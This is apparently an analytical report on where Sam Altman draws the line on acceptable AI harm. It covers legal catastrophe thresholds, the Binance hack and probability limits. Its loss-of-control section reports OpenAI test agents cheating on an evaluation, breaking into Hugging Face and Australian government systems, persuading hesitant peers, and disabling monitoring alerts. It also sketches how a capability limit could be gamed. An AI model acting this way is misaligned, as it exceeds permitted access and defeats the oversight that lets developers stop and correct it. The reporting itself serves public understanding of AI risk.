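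Both sides of the comparison leave out a lot. The benefit figures exclude most business use, scientific research and everyone outside the United States, and the number of users has grown since 2024. The harm figures exclude most of the cost of hacking, as well as surveillance, propaganda, harassment and lost jobs. Some of these omissions could be larger than the figures, so nobody can use the figures to calculate a reliable ratio. A total in dollars also doesn't show who is harmed.

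This uncertainty affects which safeguards are worthwhile. If the AI-related losses reported to the FBI were the only harm, a safeguard that halved them would save $447 million a year. It would be worthwhile if the expense and inconvenience to each of the 82 million users came to less than about $5 a year. If AI were responsible for all the online fraud reported to the FBI, the limit would be about $108. A ten-minute annual identity check might be hard to justify with a $5 limit but easy with a $108 one.

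## Catastrophic risk, and where written thresholds put it

Altman's claim about good and bad uses applies only to the harms he would tolerate. He rejected catastrophic risk whatever the benefits, so his position depends on where catastrophe begins. The remarks that reporters quoted contain no numerical threshold. Lawmakers and OpenAI have written such thresholds, and the highest is at least 40 times the lowest in casualties and 200 times in dollars.

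### The written definitions

OpenAI's main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework*, deals with "severe harm". By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition dates from April 2025, but in May OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

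California's SB 53 has a much lower threshold. The law's text, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a large loss. The loss must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

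- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that align the law with California's from January 2027. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, gives the new figure as more than 50 people. New York halved its threshold for people harmed within about three months to match another state. These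 numbers are conventions, and nobody has derived them from a theory of how much harm a society can bear.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sorts risks by type and sets no figure for deaths or damage. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May to meet both the Californian and the European rules, covers four types of risk.

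| Text | People | Money | Required cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | None in the definition |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Weapons help, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or evasion of control |
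| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| EU code of practice | No figure | No figure | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would be ten times California's figure and well below OpenAI's. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it makes the Preparedness Framework a poor guide to what the company would tolerate.

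OpenAI also now has two definitions, because the Frontier Governance Framework adopts the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. The framework mentions only "fatalities", whereas the Californian law also counts serious injuries. A gas release that killed ten people and seriously injured 300 would exceed the law's figure but not OpenAI's. OpenAI presents its figures as examples of severe harm, so the omission of injuries may just be loose drafting. Altman's phrase "really catastrophic" could refer to either definition or to something larger than both.

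The dollar figures also measure different things. If a cyberattack stopped card payments for a week and shops lost $20 billion in sales, the loss would be economic damage, but a court might not call it a loss of property. SB 53 also excludes falls in share value.

The law's "single incident" condition excludes ordinary fraud, however large the total loss. Unrelated scammers could take $1,000 each from ten million people, a loss of $10 billion, without meeting the definition. This is consistent with Altman's tolerance of scams. But the condition also excludes the gradual damage that Kasirzadeh fears. The EU's category of harmful manipulation comes closest to covering that damage, and OpenAI describes its own work on the category as exploratory. The company relies mainly on monitoring for manipulation after release because it doubts that testing beforehand is the best remedy.

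California's definition of a catastrophe covers hacking only when the model acts unsupervised or escapes control, although the legislature's preamble lists AI-enabled hacking among the catastrophic dangers. If criminals directed a frontier model to shut down a power grid and did $300 billion of damage, the law would not class the event as a catastrophe. The blackout would not be tolerable under Altman's general rule, because $300 billion of damage is hardly bounded.

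SB 53 does not forbid taking catastrophic risks either. Large developers have to publish how they assess and reduce such risks, follow what they have published, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million. A company that honestly described a large risk and followed its own framework could take that risk without violating the law. OpenAI's framework is stricter on this point because it commits the company to withholding a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", though OpenAI does not publish a figure for those levels.

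### The Binance theft

On 29 October, less than four weeks after Politico published the interview, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. Altman had said he would not give up AI's benefits for a promise of "no major hacks", and a theft this large is clearly a major hack.

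*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's account. In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a compromised programming tool. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and put him through several rounds of interviews for an invented company, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. Then they sent him a coding test that contained malware.

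On 20 October the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they ran a malicious script with stolen credentials. Within four minutes they had emptied five internet-connected wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP, and they then took bitcoin and other currencies.

The loss from the theft was more than six times SB 53's $1 billion threshold, and cryptocurrency qualifies because the law counts intangible property. By 3 November, investigators and crypto companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, but the remaining $3.45 billion or so is still well over the threshold. The theft also looks like a single incident, since the hackers prepared for five months but took the money in one operation.

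The other conditions are harder to meet. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and Constantin does not identify the model behind Binance's tool. The model must also have contributed materially to the loss, which depends on whether the hackers could have reached the two developers without it.

Even a powerful model that made a large contribution would probably not have met the requirement about conduct. The AI gave no help with a weapon. People picked the target, posed as recruiters and used the stolen credentials, so the attack had plenty of human oversight, though from criminals. The law also refers to a model that evades control. A hijacked tool that does what the hijackers want has not obviously done that, though a lawyer might argue that it evaded its rightful user when Binance lost control of it to the hackers.

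The largest cryptocurrency theft on record was probably not a catastrophe in Californian law. It falls even further short of the Preparedness Framework's threshold, at about 3 per cent of $200 billion. If an AI agent had chosen Binance and taken the same money unsupervised, the Californian definition could have applied, even though the victims would have lost the same amount. One reason for the distinction is that an agent that steals by itself has a fault that its developer can correct and that every copy of the agent may share. Police and sanctions are the more obvious response to human thieves.

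Altman's own rule gives a less certain result. Binance's customers seem to have been protected. Condon (2026), in *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*, reports that the company had reserves to cover 90 per cent of the missing assets in the same currencies and promised to reimburse everyone. The exchange closed for several days and reopened for deposits and withdrawals on Sunday 1 November. It could recover because it was rich, but the same attack on an exchange without reserves might have wiped out its customers' savings. Whether this kind of hack is bounded therefore depends partly on the victim's reserves.

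Reimbursement also doesn't stop the thieves from spending the money. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director at the FBI, pointed out that North Korea spends stolen money on weapons of mass destruction (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Nobody can trace a particular theft to a particular warhead, but a hack whose damage looks limited to the exchange could add to a catastrophic risk that Altman would find unacceptable.

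### How much AI mattered

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the only new element was that the victim had AI. He told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the hackers used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused credentials, and that "none of it required a model." Cybore sells a system for spotting suspicious activity on video calls, which gives Segal a reason to stress the fake interview, but his list of steps matches Binance's account.

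The group's record supports him too. The FBI says TraderTraitor stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025, which is also more than California's figure.

Others suspect that AI played a wider part. Constantin cites warnings from security experts that North Korean groups may be using it in cryptocurrency thefts. A language model could have helped to write a recruiter's messages or invent a company. But the hackers destroyed tools and traces as they went, so either view is hard to prove.

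Tom Robinson, co-founder of the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic, thought the hackers had probably laundered the money using ordinary automation under human oversight. Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. A simple program can move money on a schedule, though observers could easily have attributed the pattern to AI.

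On the public evidence, AI helped with one step of a long attack. That step may have been indispensable, or it may have only saved the hackers a few days, so the harm attributable to AI ranges from almost nothing to the whole $6.3 billion. Binance could narrow the range by publishing what the tool did on 20 October and what access the hackers already had. Until then, the theft is weak evidence of what criminals can do with a frontier model, though it is good evidence that companies need to secure their own AI tools.

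### A refusal needs a probability

A definition of catastrophe sets how bad an outcome has to be, but not how likely. In September Altman came close to giving a figure for likelihood. According to Sunil, Altman told Fortune's Alyson Shontell that a 10 per cent risk of AI killing people by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and insisted that OpenAI had not taken that risk and would not.

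The context suggests that by "killing people" Altman meant something much worse than a single fatal accident, though the phrase literally covers one. According to Shontell (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell*, the forecast in the news that week was a greater than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all of humanity by 2030. Altman was almost certainly rejecting that forecast.

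He was also rejecting a level of danger that other heads of AI companies have said they believe in. Shontell puts Elon Musk's estimate of the probability of doom at 10 to 20 per cent and Amodei's at 10 to 25 per cent. These estimates concern the whole field, and someone who holds one can keep building AI because they believe their own company reduces the total risk. Altman's assurance was only about OpenAI, which could keep its own contribution under 10 per cent even if the combined risk were well above that.

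Calling a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe unacceptable does not settle whether a lower chance would be acceptable. Altman also told Shontell that no gamble with humanity was acceptable, which taken literally would mean a limit of zero. No developer can meet that limit, because tests can lower the estimated chance of a catastrophe but can never show that it is zero.

If a model fails each independent test with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below some level *q*, a developer needs about 3/*q* tests without a failure. That is 3,000 tests for one in a thousand and three million for one in a million. No number of passed tests can show that *p* is zero. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. There is no series of trials for human extinction,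 so any estimate of its probability has to come from smaller failures and from argument.

The limit therefore has to be above zero, and even limits that sound strict allow a great deal. For the world's eight billion people, the expected deaths are:

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 million |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 |
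| 1 in 160,000,000 | 50 |

HSE's limit for a single member of the public allows roughly a one in a thousand chance of death over ten years. That is a small addition to the risks of one person's ordinary life, but across the world's population it comes to eight million expected deaths. For the expected toll to be 50, the number in the Californian definition, the chance would have to be one in 160 million.

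The figure of eight million expected deaths is an average of two outcomes, one in which nobody dies and one in which everyone does. People who think the end of humanity would be worse than eight billion separate deaths, because it would also prevent all later generations, should want a lower limit than the table suggests. Others will compare the figure with the lives that AI might save. If better medicines saved ten million people, accepting a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction would still reduce expected deaths. Altman's refusal rules out that trade-off above the limit, however valuable the medicines are, but permits it below, so the choice of number matters much more than the choice of verb.

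A limit of one in a thousand also needs a unit, because it could apply to each model, each year or each company. If it applied to each model and the risks were independent, 50 frontier releases that each met the limit would carry a combined risk of about 5 per cent. With the 106th release, the total would pass the 10 per cent that Altman called unacceptable.

OpenAI avoids these sums by setting thresholds for what a model can do. Its Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for most kinds of risk. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the second tier when it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches the third when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human intervention. Testers can check for these abilities without having to estimate the probability of an AI-designed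 plague, for which there is no established figure.

The framework is cautious in some respects. OpenAI treats the result of a one-off test as a minimum, because better tools may later draw more capability out of the same model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Staff record why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and what conditions might invalidate that judgement. But OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold partly by "holistic judgment", not by test results alone. Two careful teams could therefore read the same results and put a model in different tiers, and an outsider would find it hard to show that either was wrong.

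Altman described a similar approach in September, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning an evidence-backed argument that people can monitor and control the model and that it is aligned with their intentions. This requires the developer to prove safety, much as HSE requires of the operator of a chemical works. How strong the proof must be still depends on how much risk the company is willing to accept.

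### Whether Altman's tone shifted

Sunil reports that, after the Politico interview, Fortune described Altman's remarks as a "tone shift" and noted that he had been more cautious with Shontell. The description is fair about tone. In September he talked about stopping AI development if necessary and standing up to his investors, while the October remarks that made news were about accepting bad things.

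Altman's position changed much less, if it changed at all. His September statements were about the survival of humanity, and his October ones were about hacks and scams. Someone can refuse a 10 per cent chance of extinction and still accept a world with AI-written phishing emails. Altman rejected catastrophic risk in both interviews, and in October he repeated his support for slowing down.

The questions had changed too. Shontell met Altman in the week of Coxon's resignation and asked what he would do if AI could not be built safely. Politico asked how he differed from Anthropic, which invited him to stress where he was less strict. Between the two interviews, he halted a model's rollout on 28 September, which points towards more caution.

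One difference in wording weakly supports Fortune's reading. "No gamble with humanity" sounds absolute, while "the really catastrophic risk" could leave room for risks that are only somewhat catastrophic. The support is weak because it rests on one adverb in a spoken answer, especially since the September phrase is Shontell's paraphrase. A lower standard for releasing models, or a figure above 10 per cent, would be much better evidence of a real change.

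### A limit on capability

OpenAI's tiers cover particular abilities of its own models. A broader threshold would limit the overall capability of any company's models. Companies could agree to stop at such a limit and go further only after showing that they had adequate safeguards.

An agreement like this would be more definite than Altman's refusal of catastrophic risk, because it would fix a point at which companies have to stop and prove something. It would also help with risks that add up across an industry. But the companies would still have to decide how much risk may remain once the safeguards are "adequate".

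A limit on ability requires a way to measure it. One candidate is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* words it is

exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ]

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th word before seeing it. (In practice models predict pieces of words.) A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words each time. At one in four the perplexity would be 4, so a lower number means better prediction.

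Perplexity is a single number that developers can calculate easily, and models with lower perplexity have generally been more capable. But because it is an average over a great deal of text, two models with the same perplexity could differ sharply in the few abilities that matter for a catastrophe, such as designing a pathogen.

A limit on perplexity would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at running a long project or breaking into a computer without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore put its computing power into reinforcement learning and keep producing more capable agents without changing its perplexity score. A developer could game the measure even more easily by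 training a model to predict the test passages slightly worse while leaving its other abilities unchanged.

Direct tests of dangerous abilities would be harder to evade in this way, but they cost more and can miss abilities that nobody thought to test. Perplexity might still be useful as an early warning, since a sudden improvement could prompt a closer look. If it were the only limit, models could stay within it while the risk that Altman refuses to accept kept growing.

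## Loss of control, tested on OpenAI's own incidents

The one danger Altman named as unacceptable in the Politico interview was a serious loss of control to AI. By then, OpenAI had been disclosing for more than ten weeks that its own agents had got into other organisations' computers without permission. Whether those incidents cross his line depends largely on what he meant by "serious".

### Degrees of loss of control

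Loss of control could mean that an agent spends an hour deleting one engineer's files before anyone can stop it, or that a system permanently takes over a country's power grid. Altman's adjective presumably leaves out the first and covers the second. Four questions help with the cases in between:

- How long did it last?
- How far did the system get beyond the place where its developers had put it?
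- Could anyone have stopped it?
- Could people undo the damage afterwards?

The answers often go together, because a system that people can stop at once has little time to spread. But people also have to know that something is wrong. If a company can shut down an agent in a minute but takes a week to notice what the agent is doing, the company has no control over it for that week.

An incident's duration alone can be a misleading measure of its harm. An agent that fills a disk with junk for a month may do no lasting damage once someone has cleaned it up, while publishing a secret file does lasting damage in a second.

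### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, using fewer safeguards than its public products have so that it could measure their full ability. It meant the agents to stay offline and work separately, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they reached the internet, shared what they found and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took full control of one. Agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI.

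The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Every OpenAI model had failed the same 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they misjudged how OpenAI would mark it and kept going, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

The known harm was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI later added that agents had copied some private test material into a public dataset, but it found no effect on its own customers' data.

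OpenAI responded slowly. Its first alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an attack by an unknown AI system. One OpenAI team had seen agents behaving in related ways in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not grasp what it meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

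Hugging Face's response to the attack supports Altman's faith in resilience. The company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help afterwards and said that safety would come from "broad access to AI for every defender". But Hugging Face is an AI company with unusually skilled staff, and a hospital might not have noticed the attack.

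OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, built more isolated test computers and moved staff to security and alignment. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. By 26 August, some research was restarting under new controls, but the largest planned training run was still on hold.

Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts now have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This would greatly shorten the episodes that trigger an alert, so most of the remaining danger comes from those the monitors miss. Suppose the monitors catch 99 per cent of episodes and staff end each of those in half an hour, while the other 1 per cent run for eight days. The average episode would last about 2.4 hours, and the missed ones would account for four-fifths of the total time. If the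 monitors missed 5 per cent, the average would rise to about ten hours.

OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle behaviour nobody has seen before. The monitors also depend on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had found in tests of its newer model, Astra, that this reasoning can reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before.

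The damage from the intrusion was bounded. Hugging Face could replace the credentials and carry on, although it could not make the copied data private again. The intrusion fits Altman's other condition, that people understand the risk, much less well. When OpenAI restarted the tests in July, it did not yet understand what its agents had been doing, so it could not judge how far they might go.

### Australian government data

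OpenAI's agents entered Australian government websites without authorisation in June, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that the company discovered this in August and told the authorities in September through a general email address.

The most sensitive target was a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the portal contained private information but that the agents did not access individuals' medical records. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) adds that some of the files the agents reached were not public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "obviously unacceptable" but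 said there had been no broader compromise of the government's network.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the access and its handling of it, and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the company set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. On 2 October OpenAI disclosed another hack of an Australian government agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). Four days later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that OpenAI had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public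 glare*.

The damage in this case also looks limited, but the delay was worse than in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI took about two months to notice the breach, and Australia didn't hear about it for another month. If the agents had left a weakness behind, criminals could have used it throughout that time. Altman expects some harm while society works out how to become resilient, but Australian officials could not repair or learn from a breach that nobody had told them about.

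### More than 100 warnings

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began a broad review of its agents' activity. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported on 2 October that the company had alerted more than 100 organisations. That figure includes only notices sent by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) puts the data under review at roughly 50 petabytes.

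Not all of these 100 cases were break-ins. OpenAI told the Associated Press that a notice does not necessarily mean a security incident. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) gives some mild examples. The agents read public information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and OpenAI found no changes to the regulator's data or systems. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on a Department of Education website and failed. Transluce also found activity aimed at other agencies, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

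Some of the traces were small. Fortune (2026) reported that agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. They also requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, leaving someone's access key in a publicly readable log.

Most of these incidents, taken individually, are among the minor harms that Altman would tolerate. They are more worrying together because one company's models showed similar faults in many places at once, and a more harmful fault could have spread just as widely.

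The review may also lag behind the agents' activity. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes evidence from Transluce suggesting that some agents were still active in September and may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange. If those agents were OpenAI's, the controls it announced in August had not fully worked. Altman called the review "extensive and ongoing" and said that more disclosures would follow. His candour is welcome, but the ongoing review also means that OpenAI did not yet know the full extent of what its agents had done when he recommended accepting bounded risks.

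### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI halted work over its models' behaviour at least three times between July and September. On 20 July, a day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, it said it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It later paused reinforcement learning, and in late September Altman stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

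Tangermann describes the September decision more broadly, as a pause in developing frontier models after the newest one "showed too many signs of dangerous behavior". The difference matters because stopping a rollout keeps a model away from the public, but the model behind the July intrusion was never intended for release. OpenAI could have refused to sell it and still lost control of it during testing. A pause in training also delays the next, more capable model.

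Apollo Research tests models for signs of scheming against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about outside checks, arguing that some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Evaluators who see only the finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

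Even so, the September halt is the best evidence that Altman's refusal affects what OpenAI does. The company had a new model nearly ready, found reason to worry in its tests, and gave up the launch before anyone outside the company is known to have been harmed.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic said in September it had found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. This count is not comparable with OpenAI's figure of more than 100, because Anthropic counted cases of unauthorised access, while OpenAI counted notices, some of which concerned visits to public websites. But the incidents make it harder to blame the whole problem on carelessness at OpenAI, because Anthropic, which is known for caution, had the same kind of failure in the same kind of test. They also support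 Altman's statement that no laboratory has solved alignment.

However, that statement is a problem for his line. If nobody knows how to make a capable agent reliably do what its developers intend, the developers have to rely on containing it and noticing when containment fails. Those defences failed in July. Anthropic's four cases therefore belong with the Hugging Face intrusion, because agents acting on their own reached real targets during a test. Altman wants to prevent this kind of event from becoming serious.

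### Contained failures or warnings

The four questions give these answers for OpenAI's cases:

| Case | How long | How far | Stopping it | Undoing the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Eight days from break-in to OpenAI's first alert | Dozens of servers at one company, and a cluster inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alert | New credentials, but no way to make copied data private again |
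| Australia, June | About two months before OpenAI noticed | At least four agencies | OpenAI noticed only afterwards | No broader compromise, but agents had reached non-public files |
| The wider review | At least May to July, and possibly September | More than 100 organisations received notices | New controls from July onwards | Often nothing to undo |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Before public release | No known outside victim | Altman halted the rollout | No known outside damage |

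None of these incidents permanently transferred power to an AI system, which would be the most serious kind. On one reading, they were early failures of the sort a careful industry learns from. The damage was small, and OpenAI could act once it knew what was happening. The agents were trying to get a high test score and often got in one another's way. Some declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

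OpenAI also has evidence that the test conditions made the behaviour much more likely. When it gave models the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure during the same hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold. But companies run agents in enormous numbers. If one run in 1,000 went wrong without those protections and one in 100,000 with them, a million protected runs would still produce ten failures.

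The other reading is that OpenAI was already running the risk that Altman says nobody should accept. The harm was small mainly because the agents were looking for answers to a test. For eight days, little that OpenAI did would have stopped them from taking something more valuable. One agent recognised that it should not attack Hugging Face and hesitated, but went ahead when another agent told it to. An alignment method is a weak defence if it works on some agents but others can talk them into misbehaving.

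OpenAI's own statements support this reading. It called the intrusion a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching "a level of capability that could allow for real loss of control". Its technical report, which CyberScoop quotes, describes the intrusion as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Amodei's forecast of an internet-wide botnet assumes much the same behaviour in stronger agents.

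A run of minor incidents cannot settle which reading is right. If each escape had a 2 per cent chance of becoming severe, there would be about a 55 per cent chance that 30 escapes all stayed minor. People looking back on that clean record might conclude that escapes were harmless, even though the chance of at least one severe outcome had been about 45 per cent. The real probability is unknown, and it changes with each new model.

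The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because one is about the damage and the other is about the risk. A driver who falls asleep and wakes on the hard shoulder has done no harm but has taken a serious risk. Altman's rule is about which risks to accept, so a good outcome does not show that OpenAI followed it. By his own condition of understanding, OpenAI should not have resumed the July tests when it did. It is much less certain that OpenAI was also risking a catastrophe. The agents in those tests had shown they could break into computers, which is far from showing they could have kept control of anything once people were trying to stop them.

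### What OpenAI has done since October

The incidents continued after the interview. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* (2026), OpenAI had admitted by mid-October that its agents had weakened and disabled alerts on a system that monitors for misbehaviour. The company also said that it had no satisfying explanation and was planning stricter safety requirements.

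The main new step came on 16 November, when OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. The groups work on OpenAI's premises within an agreed scope and publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

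Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at training, evaluation and internal use, including the stages at which the summer's incidents happened. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay in which its staff will check how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

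This is less than Altman had promised. He had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the four groups credible and was glad that OpenAI had allowed the work voluntarily. But his *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argued that the company appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge of 12 September, because it presented the programme as fulfilling the weaker White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Apollo had argued for employee-equivalent access only seven weeks before it accepted a narrower arrangement as a first step.

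In late May, one OpenAI team had seen something that the people handling security in July did not understand. An assessor who could talk to any team and read any internal channel might have connected the two. An assessor with a fixed list of questions would have done so only if the subject was already on the list. OpenAI's protocols do provide for discussions with employees, so an assessor's chance of making such a connection depends largely on how freely those discussions take place.

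Disclosure has a similar weakness, because for now people outside OpenAI depend heavily on its willingness to report its own failures, although Transluce and other independent researchers have found several that it had not disclosed. In September OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misalignment incidents during training, evaluation and deployment. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". He wanted lawmakers to expand them.

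All this has probably made a repeat of what happened in July less likely, but OpenAI still accepts some risk. It was restarting some research in late August, and a month later Altman described the review of its agents' past behaviour as still in progress. A company that would accept no risk of losing control would have waited for the results. OpenAI's conduct fits a policy of accepting a small risk, under which it could reasonably restart with better monitoring.

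The policy may be defensible, since OpenAI can learn little about controlling agents without running any. But the policy would be easier to check if OpenAI stated in advance which findings would make it stop. Its 30-minute limit is already such a rule for single alerts. A rule for whole training programmes could, for example, require training to stop if agents disable a monitor and nobody can explain why. The outside assessors could then report whether OpenAI had followed it.

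## Who may accept these harms on everyone's behalf

OpenAI still decides for itself which findings are serious enough to stop its work. Many of Altman's critics objected to that kind of power more than to the line he drew.

Sunil reports that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said "no dice" to the idea that "a handful of tech oligarchs" should decide what is safe for everyone else. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, paraphrased Altman's message as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". In *'Freaking Insane'* (2026), the progressive news site Common Dreams described critics as horrified.

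DeSantis's objection would stand even if Altman had put the line in the right place. Marcus attacked Altman's motives and how the benefits of the trade are distributed. Their remarks contain three complaints that are easy to confuse: the people exposed to the harm never agreed to it, they may not be the people who gain, and Altman profits from the trade he is judging. Each complaint needs its own remedy. For example, paying victims would not give them a say, and a decision-maker with nothing to gain could still impose a risk on people who had refused it.

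Altman's general position has had serious defenders for years. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, unless opponents make a strong case that they will cause serious harm. He thought that planning around worst cases would keep a society from reaching the best outcomes, and that courts, insurance and changing habits could deal with most problems later. On this view, nobody has to accept harms on the public's behalf in advance, because innovators answer for them afterwards. The argument therefore depends on courts being able to hold a company like OpenAI responsible.

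### Florida's request

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June. His office's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman and five OpenAI entities as defendants. In its announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the office accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), the state wants civil penalties and limits on collecting children's data.

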